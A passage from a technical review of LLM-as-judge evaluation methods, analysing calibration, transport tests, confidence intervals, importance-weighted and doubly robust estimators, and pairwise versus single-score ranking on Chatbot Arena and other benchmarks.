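If a policy fails, they advise fitting a new map with labels from that policy, or reporting no value for it. The ranking may still be right, because equal errors on two policies cancel when the two are compared.

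With the suggested sample, a policy can easily pass even when its error is larger than its gap to the next policy. In Sood's sample, the residuals would have a standard deviation of about 0.21. Detecting an error with 80% power would then take 50 labels per policy for an error of 0.083, 200 for 0.041, and about 860 for 0.02.

The true mean can be zero only because errors cancel. A map might overrate a policy's answers to coding prompts by 0.05 and underrate its answers to writing prompts by the same amount. If the two types are equally common, the policy's estimated value is right. If coding prompts later make up 80% of the traffic, the estimate is 0.03 too high. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately within ten bands of the score, and within user groups where fairness matters.

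A team that has bought the labels can add the mean residual to the estimate instead of just testing it. This removes the bias whether or not the policy would have passed the test, but adds noise, with a standard error of about 0.015 for 200 labels. Landesberg and Narayan mention this option for policies that fail, but prefer a new map.

### The failure on programming problems

Landesberg and Narayan's programming experiment illustrates the test. GPT-4o mini judged programs, including its own, by estimating the chance that each would pass its tests. The experiment used 257 problems from the MBPP set, with repeated runs giving 974 samples.

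| Policy | True pass rate | Mean residual | Calibrated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard prompt (base) | 87.4% | used for calibration | – |
| GPT-4o, expert prompt | 87.2% | passed the test | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 87.4% | passed the test | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | 87.4% |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | −0.280 | 84.0% |

The last column subtracts the mean residual from the true pass rate. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the −0.065 to GPT-4o mini judging its own programs. For the buggy policy, they cite sparse data, since 31% of its scores fell below the base policy's 10th percentile, where few labels were available to fit the map.

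The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the judge could barely tell working programs from broken ones. If it could not tell them apart at all, the map would give every policy the base policy's pass rate, and GPT-4o mini's estimate matched that rate to the decimal. The buggy policy's pass rate was 31 points lower than the base policy's, but its estimate was only 3 points lower. Landesberg and Narayan report a J of just 0.05 for code correctness. Self-preference may have contributed, but a judge this weak would have produced roughly the same residual for any policy with an 80.9% pass rate. The two policies that passed had almost the same pass rate as the base policy, so they would have passed even with a useless judge.

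Landesberg and Narayan also report that calibration reduced the error by 18% with 49 labels and by 84% with 974. They measured this only on the two policies that passed. The last column of the next table shows the error to expect from averaging the base policy's m labels without using the judge, √(0.874 × 0.126 / m).

| Labels | Raw judge scores | Calibrated scores | Base policy's label average |
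|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.047 |
| 97 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| 244 | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 487 | 0.048 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 974 | 0.048 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

Calibration did little better than the label average, so most of the improvement probably came from the labels. The calculation assumes that the samples are independent. Repeated runs on the same problems are not, but the match is close at every size except the smallest.

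A team should therefore check that calibrated scores correlate with the labels before relying on the transport test. With an uninformative judge, only policies that happen to be as good as the base policy pass, so the test fails for the policies the team most needs to tell apart from it. Small samples can also miss this failure. An error of 0.065 on right-or-wrong labels reaches significance about 22% of the time with 50 labels and 65% with 200, before any correction for testing several policies.

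### Intervals that include calibration error

The usual confidence interval for a calibrated average ignores uncertainty in the calibration map. If the labelled sample happens to contain unusually good responses, the map makes most of the predictions too high, and adding prompts doesn't average out this shared error.

With the figures from Sood's sample and a straight-line map, 5,000 predictions have a standard error of about 0.001, which gives an interval of ±0.002. Fitting the map to 250 labels adds a standard error of about 0.013, so the correct interval is about ±0.026, roughly ten times as wide. In the Arena experiment, intervals that ignored the error from fitting the map usually missed the true value.

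One remedy is to refit the map several times, leaving out a different fifth of the labels each time, and add the variance between the resulting estimates. Landesberg and Narayan found that these intervals were still somewhat too narrow, because the method does not correct the bias from fitting the map to some of the same responses it then evaluates. They recommend a *bootstrap* with 2,000 rounds. Each round redraws the prompts at random with replacement, refits the map and recomputes the estimate, including the residual correction. The spread of the 2,000 estimates gives the interval.

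Ranking two policies requires a confidence interval for the difference between their scores. When both estimates use the same calibration map, much of the map's error cancels in the difference, so the order may be clear even if the policies' separate intervals are wide and overlap. Fiedler resamples the same prompts for both models and recomputes the difference each time. This interval covers random error in the map and the prompts, but not a failure of transport, where the map does not hold for one of the policies being compared.

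## Thirteen estimators compared on Chatbot Arena prompts

In the running example, GPT-5 labelled every response from all five policies. This let Landesberg and Narayan test thirteen estimators by hiding most of the labels, estimating each policy's value from the rest, and checking the resulting rankings against the order of the policies' average labels. Calibration made the estimated values far more accurate but barely improved the rankings. The methods that relied only on the base policy's old responses ranked the policies no better than chance.

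### The design

The researchers tested five prompt sample sizes, up to the full 4,961, and five oracle fractions (the share of the base policy's responses that were labeled), from 5% to 100%. They ran each of the 25 combinations with 50 random seeds, using a different selection of prompts and labeled responses for each seed. This gave 1,250 evaluations per estimator and 16,250 in all.

The estimators differ mainly in which responses they use. Some average the judge scores of *fresh* responses, which each candidate policy generated for the evaluation. Importance weighting uses only *logged* responses, which the base policy had already generated. Doubly robust estimators use both.

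| Estimator | Responses | Error | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge averages | fresh | 0.083 | 90.9% |
| Calibrated scores | fresh | 0.022 | 91.8% |
| Calibrated scores, adjusted for length | fresh | 0.026 | 94.4% |
| Raw importance weights | logged | 0.160 | 38% |
| Stabilized importance weights | logged | 0.025 | 47% |
| Doubly robust, stabilized weights | both | 0.023 to 0.026 | 94.1% |

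Error is the root-mean-square difference between the estimated value and the average oracle label, adjusted for noise in that average. Error excludes the unhelpful policy but pairwise accuracy includes it, which matters a great deal for the fifth row.

### Fresh responses

Calibration on the judge score alone removed almost three quarters of the error but corrected only about one in ten of the wrongly ordered pairs. The raw error of 0.083 is close to the judge's bias of 0.086 on the base policy in Sood's sample, so most of that error is probably a bias that the policies share, which does not affect their order.

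By contrast, adding response length raised the error slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026, but cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs by almost a third. Top-1 accuracy, the share of evaluations that ranked the best policy first, was 89.5%, compared with 79.6% for raw averages. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the gain to the judge's tendency to score long answers higher, which favours some policies more than others.

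The rise in error probably comes from fitting a more complicated map to the same labels. Much of that fitting error shifts the estimates for all the policies up or down together, so it does little harm to the ranking. A team that chose whichever of these two estimators gave more accurate values would pick the worse one for ranking.

The experiment did not measure regret, so it is unclear how much quality the wrong choices would cost.

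### 94% on average and 99% at full size

The study's best-known result is that calibrated scores rank 99% of pairs correctly with labels on only 5% of the base policy's responses, the setting that costs $4.05. Landesberg and Narayan's early description of the software, *CJE*, quoted only the 99% figure. The current documentation also gives the averages over all 25 settings, which are 92% without the length adjustment and 94% with it. In the paper, the researchers also call 94% more representative.

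The 99% is a rounded average of 98.7% over 50 seeds in one of the 25 settings, the one with every prompt and 5% labels. If the other four settings with every prompt did about as well, the remaining twenty averaged 93.3%. The runs with every prompt also benefit, as described earlier, from using the same responses as the reference ranking. A team drawing a thousand fresh prompts should expect a result closer to 93.3%, and only if its policies are as easy to tell apart.

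The unhelpful policy adds four easy pairs, which inflate these figures. The last column below leaves out those pairs, on the assumption that every estimator ranked that policy last.

| Estimator | All ten pairs | Wrong pairs per evaluation | Six pairs without the unhelpful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge averages | 90.9% | 0.91 | 85% |
| Calibrated scores | 91.8% | 0.82 | 86% |
| Calibrated scores, adjusted for length | 94.4% | 0.56 | 91% |

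One of these six pairs is base and its clone, which have no true order. In Sood's sample, the judge gave them the same score on 12 of 14 shared prompts. Errors on this pair don't reflect an estimator's quality, so it would help to know how many of the 0.56 wrong pairs come from it.

The study reports accuracy only as an average over pairs, but the top-1 figure implies that accuracy on the five pairs with a real difference is between 89% and 98%. In 10.5% of evaluations the wrong policy was named the winner, which means at least one pair that includes the best policy was also wrong. If neither base nor clone is the best policy, the base–clone pair can therefore account for at most 0.46 of the 0.56 errors per evaluation. If one of them is the best, the pair can account for at most 0.105, because reversing it would produce a wrong winner.

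The method ranges from nearly perfect on every comparison that matters to reversing one close pair in nine, which is much less impressive than 99%.

The full-size accuracy of 98.7% likewise means six or seven wrong pairs out of 500, all of which could be base-clone pairs.

### Reweighting old responses

Importance weighting is attractive because it promises to evaluate a new policy without running it. Suppose the base policy has two ways of answering a prompt, a good answer worth 0.9 and a poor one worth 0.5, and gives each half the time. Its value is 0.70. A candidate gives the good answer 80% of the time. Each logged good answer then counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each poor one 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times, so the weighted average is

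0.5 × 1.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.82.

This is also what the candidate would earn if it ran, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5. In general, if A is the policy that wrote the logs and B is the candidate,

V_B = E_A[W × Y], with W = p_B(response | prompt) / p_A(response | prompt).

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities that each policy would write that response, and E_A is an average over A's responses. In practice, calibrated scores R replace most of the labels, and the estimator divides by the total weight:

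estimate = Σ WᵢRᵢ / Σ Wᵢ.

The identity is exact as long as A could have written anything that B would write. Its weakness is that the weights can be extreme. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of hundreds of token probabilities. If the candidate gives each of 300 tokens a probability 5% lower than the base policy does, the weight is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about two ten-millionths. The weights Landesberg and Narayan computed for the premium policy spanned 130 powers of ten.

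A few responses then decide the whole estimate. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*,

ESS = (Σ Wᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of responses if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single response has all the weight. For the parallel universe, premium and unhelpful policies, it was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the sample, equivalent to 20 to 35 responses out of 4,961.

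Raw weights put 38% of pairs in the right order (a τ of about −0.24), which is worse than the near-random ranking one would expect from so few responses. One possible reason is that a weight shrinks with every additional token on which the candidate and base disagree, so the responses with the largest weights are likely to be short. The estimates for very different candidates would then all reflect the quality of base's short answers. If those answers scored below average, candidates that are better than base would look worse.

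### Unreliable probabilities

The clone is a check on the weights themselves. Because it is the same model with the same instruction, every weight should be 1 and the effective sample size should be 100%, but it was 26%.

Finding p_B requires *teacher forcing*, which computes how likely the model would have been to write a response that another policy wrote. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the clone's result to servers that return slightly different probabilities for the same request and to rounding errors that build up over a long response. If the errors in the total log-probability follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.2, the effective sample size falls to about a quarter. Over 300 tokens with independent errors, that corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.07 per token.

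Few teams could run this procedure anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer it for their chat models at the time of the study, and Fireworks AI was the only host of open models that the researchers found reliable. Even on Fireworks, they lost 39 of the original 5,000 prompts to missing or invalid probabilities.

### How stabilized weights lose the ranking

The researchers expected smoothing the weights to solve the problem. Their procedure fits one non-decreasing and one non-increasing function of the judge score to the raw weights, and adds a constant weight of 1 as a third option. It then blends the three so that the weighted scores vary as little as possible, rescales the blended weights to average 1, and limits their variance.

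The method put only 47% of pairs of policies in the right order, even though it did very well on the usual diagnostic, effective sample size, which rose from under 1% to over 80%. The error of its estimates also fell from 0.160 to 0.025, about as low as for calibrated fresh responses.

An effective sample size near 100% means that the weights are nearly equal. If they were exactly equal, the estimate for every candidate would be base's own average, and there would be no ranking at all. How far an estimate can move from that average follows from the formula. With weights that average 1, the difference between the weighted and the plain average is the covariance of weights and scores, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations:

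|estimate − base average| ≤ (standard deviation of scores) × √(n/ESS − 1).

Calibrated scores have a standard deviation of about 0.09, assuming a linear map and the correlation and spread in Sood's sample. The last column uses this value in the formula.

| Policy | ESS, raw weights | ESS, stabilized weights | Largest possible distance from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 0.009 |
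| Parallel universe | 0.6% | 95.4% | 0.019 |
| Premium | 0.7% | 82.1% | 0.041 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 0.038 |

The unhelpful policy is about 0.6 worse than base, but the stabilized estimate can put it at most 0.04 below base. Even with a perfect judge, whose scores would vary as much as the labels do, the limit would be 0.10. The method can therefore hardly distinguish a policy that deliberately misleads users from one that tries to help them.

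The low error of 0.025 is consistent with this. The clone, premium and parallel universe policies all have values fairly close to base's, so an estimator that returns roughly base's value for every policy will be roughly right about all three. The error excludes the one policy for which that estimate is badly wrong. Including it would raise the error above 0.2.

A blend chosen only for low variance may lose information about the candidate. Any method that shrinks estimates toward a common value has the same risk. A team testing such a method should check whether it correctly ranks a policy known to be bad.

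### What the logs contain

Landesberg and Narayan offer a different explanation for the failure of the stabilized weights: the logs rarely contain responses typical of the candidate. They score each response by its average surprisal per token under the candidate, and count it as typical if it scores no higher than 90% of the candidate's own responses. Coverage is the share of logged responses that are typical.

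They also derive a lower limit on the standard error of importance weighting. Let α be the share of the candidate's own responses that are typical (0.9 by definition), β the coverage, and σ the smallest standard deviation that the label of any single typical response can have. Then

standard error ≥ (σ/√n) × (α/√β) × √(1 + χ²).

The term χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their probability among the typical responses. The next table separates the two factors.

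| Policy | Coverage β | Factor from coverage, α/√β | Combined factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 79.6% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Parallel universe | 49.4% | 1.3 | 61 |
| Premium | 19.0% | 2.1 | 24 |
| Unhelpful | 25.6% | 1.8 | 38 |

A factor of 24 is prohibitive because, by this bound, 4,961 logged responses provide no more information about the premium policy than nine of its own responses would. Low coverage contributes only about a factor of two. Nearly all of the loss comes from χ², which measures how unequal the weights are within the typical region, and the researchers calculated χ² from the same unreliable probabilities. For the clone, coverage should be 90% and the combined factor about 1, so errors in the probabilities probably account for most of its factor of 1.9.

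The bound also applies only to estimators that use the true weights. It explains why raw weights are too noisy to be useful. Stabilized weights are not noisy, but they fail because they bias every candidate's estimate toward base's, and more logs would not reduce that bias.

A simulation in the paper supports the idea that long responses make importance weighting less accurate even when the probabilities are exact. The researchers generated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, with candidates that differed from the logging policy by a small, medium or large amount. For medium and large differences, coverage fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400, and the error of importance weighting grew from about 0.02 to 0.5. The error from fresh responses stayed near 0.01 at every length.

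The Arena policies had coverage of 19% to 49%, much higher than the simulation suggests for typical chatbot answers. Real policies may overlap more than the simulated ones, or the measure may overstate coverage, since a bland answer can score as unsurprising under a model that would never have written it. The researchers say they cannot cleanly separate the effect of poor coverage from that of unreliable probabilities.

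They advise against relying on logs alone when coverage is below 70%. Only the clone reaches that threshold, and there is no need to evaluate a policy against itself. Logs alone may still be enough for short outputs, such as choosing one tool from a list, where there are few possible responses and the logs contain each of them many times.

### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator starts from predictions for the candidate's fresh responses and uses the logs to correct them. If q is the predicted label of a response,

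V_B = E_B[q] + E_A[W × (Y − q)].

The estimator is called doubly robust because the sum is correct if either the weights or the predictions are right. The right weights make the second term equal the average prediction error on the candidate's responses, so adding it corrects for poor predictions. If the predictions are right instead, Y − q averages zero for every kind of response, so the sum is correct even with poor weights.

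In theory, combining the two methods should beat either one alone, and an early release of Landesberg and Narayan's software offered the combination "for maximum accuracy". In the experiment, it ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for fresh responses alone. The two figures are practically the same, since both come from the same five policies and the same prompts.

The near-tie follows from how the researchers built the estimator. They used calibrated scores in place of Y and the same kind of calibrated score for q. The two scores come from versions of one map fitted to slightly different sets of labels, so the difference between them is close to zero and the estimator is almost the same as the direct estimator. Raw weights can still magnify that small difference, and they doubled the error from 0.023 to 0.046.

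The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a doubly robust estimator could perform with oracle labels in the correction. They would probably help little on these logs, because the labels are on base's responses, where the calibration is already right on average, and applying the correction to another policy would require usable weights. The current version of *CJE* no longer includes importance weighting or doubly robust estimation, but both remain available in an old release.

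### The transport audit

Fresh responses avoid the problem of weights but still depend on transport, because all the labels come from the base policy. Landesberg and Narayan tested transport with labels on a quarter of each policy's responses, about 1,240 per policy. Because they ran four tests, they divided the 5% error rate by four. Only the unhelpful policy failed, with a mean residual of −0.31.

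Even with this many labels, the test had 80% power only for errors of about 0.03 or more, given the residual standard deviation in Sood's sample and the uncertainty in the map. The premium policy would usually have passed even if its error had been 0.02.

The audit's three passes out of four are weaker evidence about new system prompts in general than they may appear. The clone was bound to pass, barring bad luck. Premium and parallel universe are the only two realistic candidates, and both use Llama models. The audit therefore provides no evidence that base's labels will work for every model when a team compares models from several companies, whose answers differ more in style.

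The developers have become more cautious about this since the paper. *CJE* now marks every estimate for a policy without its own labels as "borrowed calibration" and warns that the interval does not account for the calibration failing to transport to that policy. It also recommends at least 20 random labels for each policy compared.

### How often the intervals were right

The 95% intervals around raw judge averages never contained the true value, because they were much narrower than the judge's bias.

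For calibrated scores, Landesberg and Narayan compared an ordinary interval, which treats the calibration map as exact, with the two remedies described earlier. Each percentage comes from 600 intervals, one for each combination of three policies, four sample sizes and 50 seeds.

| Oracle fraction | Ordinary interval | Refitting without a fifth of the labels | Bootstrap with residual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
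| 5% | 22% | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 30% | 80% | 96% |
| 25% | 42% | 84% | 97% |
| 50% | 56% | 87% | 97% |

With labels on 5% of responses, the actual errors were about nine times as large as the ordinary intervals implied. The bootstrap corrected this almost completely. Its intervals were slightly too wide at higher oracle fractions, which may be because the estimates and reference values share prompts. The intervals account for random variation in which prompts are drawn, but some of that variation affects both the estimates and the reference values and cancels when they are compared.

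The developers later reran the test with the software's current default intervals, which are quicker to compute. According to the *CJE* documentation, these intervals covered the reference value 93.9% of the time across all 25 settings, or 95.6% with the length adjustment.

Good coverage does not show that an estimator ranks policies well. Intervals from raw importance weights contained the true value 98% of the time because they were wide enough to include almost any plausible value, yet the method ordered most pairs of policies wrongly. The coverage figures exclude the unhelpful policy, so they describe how the intervals behave when transport holds at least approximately.

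### A model as the standard

Because the judge and the oracle are both OpenAI models with the same instructions, they may share preferences that people do not have. If both reward a confident tone, for example, the study counts the judge as right. The *CJE* documentation calls the experiment a "model-reference study, not human validation".

It also reports a check against physicians' grades on part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Both judges scored too high, GPT-4o mini by 24.5 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.0. After calibration on 5% of the grades, the estimates came within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the result from all the grades. This is encouraging for calibration with human labels, but the check used a single split of existing data and measured values, not rankings.

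### Longer lists of policies

All 16,250 evaluations ranked the same five policies, so the variation across the 50 seeds reflects the choice of prompts and labels but not the choice of policies. The researchers also kept the number of policies at five, although the case for a cheap judge is strongest when there are many.

The best estimator found the winner 89.5% of the time among five policies, four of which are real contenders. If its precision stayed the same and every rival were equally far behind the best policy, a rough estimate from the equal-gap formula is that top-1 accuracy would fall to about 70% with twenty contenders and about 57% with fifty.

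Real lists have some weak candidates, which would make finding the best one easier, but their top candidates tend to be closer together. The calculation also assumes that the calibration holds equally well for every added policy, which is less likely with fifty candidates of different styles.

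## Scoring responses singly or in pairs

All thirteen estimators used scores that the judge gave to one response at a time. A judge can instead read two policies' responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. This avoids many of the ties that compressed scores produce, but if every pair of policies is compared, the number of judge calls grows with the square of the number of policies. Comparing every policy with one fixed policy, the *anchor*, requires fewer calls.

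| Format | Judge calls per prompt, K policies | 5 policies | 50 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | K | 5 | 50 |
| All pairs | K(K − 1)/2 | 10 | 1,225 |
| One anchor | K − 1 | 4 | 49 |

For 50 policies and 5,000 prompts, scoring each response singly costs $35 at the running case's price. Comparing every pair of policies on every prompt would cost about $860 if a comparison cost the same as a score. A comparison costs more because the judge has to read two responses. Token counts in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) imply that it uses about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many tokens as a single score.

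A team can also compare a random sample of the pairs. Remeli and Hardt ranked 27 models on GSM8K with about a fifth of the possible comparisons and put only 7.4% of model pairs in the wrong order.

### Win rates and the Bradley-Terry model

Policy A's *win rate* against B is the share of prompts on which A's response beats B's, with a tie counting as half a win. A's overall win rate is the average of its win rates against all its rivals.

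The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each policy a strength s and assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most likely. At those strengths, each policy's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose a judge compares three policies on 100 prompts:

| Comparison | Actual wins | Wins predicted by the model |
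|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 64 |
| B over C | 60 | 64 |
| A over C | 80 | 76 |

The fitted strengths are 0.58 for A, 0 for B and −0.58 for C. No strengths fit all three results exactly, but these predict the correct totals of 140 wins for A, 100 for B and 60 for C.

When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the model ranks policies in the same order as their win rates. It is more useful when some pairs have few comparisons or none. If the team had never compared A with C, the model would multiply the odds from the other two pairs (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) and predict that A wins 69% of the time. In this example, the true figure is 80%.

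The model also assumes that there are no cycles. Suppose that A beats B on 60% of prompts, B beats C on 60% and C beats A on 60%. With equal numbers of comparisons, all three tie. If the team compares A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the model ranks them A, C, B. If the team instead compares B with C ten times as often, the order becomes B, A, C. More data would not resolve this, because the order depends on how the comparisons are divided among the pairs.

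*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing each comparison's weight by the probability of choosing that pair. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by estimating the probability of each outcome, including a tie, for each pair and computing a score such as the average win rate from those probabilities.

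### When the best average loses most comparisons

Suppose policy A scores 0.80 on four prompts and 0.20 on a fifth, while policy B scores 0.75 on all five. B has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.68, but A wins four of the five pairwise comparisons. Averaging single scores and counting pairwise wins therefore rank the two policies in opposite orders, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

When two policies are compared, ranking by average score depends on the mean of their prompt-by-prompt score differences, while ranking by Bradley-Terry depends on the median. *Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed 296 evaluations of systems for translation, summarization, image captioning and dialogue. In about 30% of them, the choice between mean, median and Bradley-Terry changed which systems counted as best. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*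 (2022) gives an example in which the translation system with the highest average significantly beat only three of its nine rivals.

Peyrard and colleagues recommend Bradley-Terry because a few extreme scores can sway an average. Their simulations support this but treat extreme scores as noise added to a system's true strength. That is reasonable for a crude automatic metric that sometimes gives wrong scores. But if a policy gives a terrible answer to one prompt in five, the low scores are part of its quality. Since policy value is an average, B is the right choice and picking A has a regret of 0.07.

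### Ties and accuracy in Sood's sample

Sood argues that judges are better at ordering responses than at measuring their quality. He matched 49 pairs of responses in which the base policy and another policy had answered the same prompt. The judge scores tied on 46.9% of them and agreed with the oracle on 84.6% of the rest. His breakdown by policy gives these counts:

| Policy compared with base | Pairs | Ties | Right | Wrong |
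|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 14 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Parallel universe | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Unhelpful | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 23 | 22 | 4 |

The unhelpful policy accounts for 18 of the 22 correct answers. On the other two policies, the judge was right four times and wrong four times. The sample is too small to show whether the judge can rank similar policies.

Sood also compared responses by subtracting one single score from the other, so his results can't show whether asking the judge for a direct comparison works better. His larger analysis pairs up the 480 labelled base responses, mostly across different prompts. The judge ordered 64% of these pairs correctly, counting ties as half right. Two normally distributed ratings with a correlation of 0.39 would agree on the order of 63% of pairs, so the comparisons contain about as much information as the weak correlation.

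His estimator is useful all the same. It applies calibration to win rates:

1. For each prompt, subtract B's judge score from A's, or ask the judge directly how strongly it prefers A.
2. On a labelled sample, learn how often the oracle prefers A for each size of difference.
3. Apply this map to every prompt and average the results.

The map he fitted to his sample converts a score difference of 0.05 into a 55% chance of winning, 0.10 into 60%, and a tie into 50%. Suppose the judge scores policies A and B equally on 60 of 100 prompts, A higher by 0.05 on 30, and A lower by 0.05 on 10. A wins three quarters of the prompts without a tie, but its calibrated win rate over all 100 is only 51%. Because the map treats every tie as an even chance, it would miss the advantage of a policy that usually wins when the judge's scores are equal. The map must also hold from one pair of policies to another.

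### Choosing a response and ranking policies

Landesberg, one of the two researchers behind the thirteen-estimator study, tested direct comparisons on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. His task was *best-of-four* selection, in which the judge chooses the best of four responses to one prompt. The responses came from the same kinds of policies as in the running case, without the unhelpful one. He measured the share of the attainable gain:

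(quality of the chosen response − quality of a random response) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random response).

Single scores captured 21.0% of it. They tied on two thirds of the pairs, and the judge found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, where the judge chose between two responses instead of four, direct comparison raised the share from 21.1% to 61.2% and cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. The pairs included 500 easy ones with the unhelpful policy. In a best-of-four version, the share rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost no prompt had all six comparisons.

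When Landesberg ran all six comparisons on every prompt, they did worse than single scores. The share fell from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens.

The same judge may also not have produced both results in the 7,000-pair test. Landesberg names GPT-5 for both, but GPT-5's single scores captured 79.8% of the gain on the 40 prompts and only 21.0% on the 5,000. The newer GPT-5.2 captured 69.4% on a sample of 500. Landesberg and Narayan's data contain the same five policies, and the judge scores stored there came from the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano. If the new benchmark reused those scores, much of the rise to 61.2% reflects a stronger judge.

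Even a genuine gain of that size would not carry over directly to ranking policies, because a ranking can average over thousands of prompts rather than relying on one, as Landesberg also points out. The table covers a case where the better of two policies gives the better response on 60% of prompts. Its figures are calculated from rounded tie and accuracy rates for his 7,000 pairs, with ties broken at random. The calculation uses only which response the judge rated higher, on the assumption that the judge's errors do not depend on which policy wrote the response.

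| Format | Picks the better response to one prompt | Ranks the better policy first, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 60% | 97.8% |
| Direct comparison | 80% | over 99.9% |

Single scores are barely better than chance on one prompt, but over many prompts they rank the two policies correctly almost every time. Direct comparison would still help, because it would rank them correctly 97.8% of the time with about 270 prompts. With only two policies, it also needs one judge call per prompt instead of two.

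### When comparisons match accuracy

Remeli and Hardt tested whether a judge's pairwise choices rank whole models correctly, using five benchmarks with known answers. They hid the answers from the judge and asked it which of two responses was more likely to be correct. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to its choices and checked the resulting ranking against the models' true accuracy. With the small open model gpt-oss-20b as judge, the ranking put 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order on four of the benchmarks.

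The fifth was SimpleQA, where the judge answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly. Comparisons put 20% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38% when the same judge marked single answers. With OpenAI's stronger o3 as judge, marking single answers worked as well as comparisons on SimpleQA and slightly better on average across the five benchmarks. Comparisons therefore helped most when the judge was weak, although another weak judge, Gemma 3 27B, did better with single answers. Comparisons also took about two to five times as many judge calls.

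In almost 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. These pairs still helped show which model was more accurate, partly because weaker models often failed to stop after their final answer and repeated themselves. When Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to an answer, the judge chose it much less often. This signal would be missing if all of a team's candidates finished cleanly. Remeli and Hardt also removed models within one percentage point of each other, which made the rest easier to rank. Their results cover only questions with a known answer.

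### Comparing every policy with one anchor

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests. They then ranked the models again using only the comparisons with one anchor, and repeated this with each of the 22 models as the anchor.

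With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model. Using it as the anchor gave a ranking that correlated with the all-pairs ranking at τ = 0.96. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set, at τ = 0.82. Very weak models also made poor anchors.

An anchor helps to order two policies only on prompts where they get different verdicts against it. If the anchor beats both by the same margin, the two judge calls don't show which policy is better. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. The judge could call a win slight or clear, so some of these prompts still separated two losing models. But on average, two models got different verdicts on only 45% of prompts with o3 as the anchor, compared with 61% with o3-mini, the most informative anchor.

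Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts an anchor-based comparison needs for a one-sided test at the 5% level to have 80% power.

| Share of informative prompts won by the better policy | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3-mini as anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

The benchmark's 750 prompts are enough for a 60% share but not for 55%, whichever anchor the team picks. Close competitors probably need more prompts than the table shows, because the 45% and 61% are averages over all pairs, and similar policies are likely to get the same verdict more often.

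Running all pairs produced a ranking only slightly closer to human votes on Chatbot Arena than using an anchor did. The all-pairs ranking had a τ of 0.495 with the human ranking, compared with 0.480 for the average anchor. Both matched the human order on about 75% of model pairs, although running all pairs took eleven times as many comparisons. Most of the remaining disagreement must come from differences between the judge and the voters. A bad anchor still made the ranking worse, and with o3 as the anchor, τ was only 0.32.

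A good anchor is therefore about as strong as the candidates. A team can check this with little judging, because ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative anchors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair when there are three or fewer policies. They also suggest using a natural baseline when one exists, such as the current product, and drawing conclusions only about how each candidate compares with it. The current product is a poor anchor for ranking the candidates if nearly all of them beat it easily.

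### Position bias and other costs

A judge's choice can depend on which response it reads first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that reversing the order in 1,120 pairs produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3 4B and 76% with Llama 3 8B.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same judge's verdict changed with the order on 329 pairs, and on 273 of those the judge chose whichever response came second. A team can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment learned on another task.

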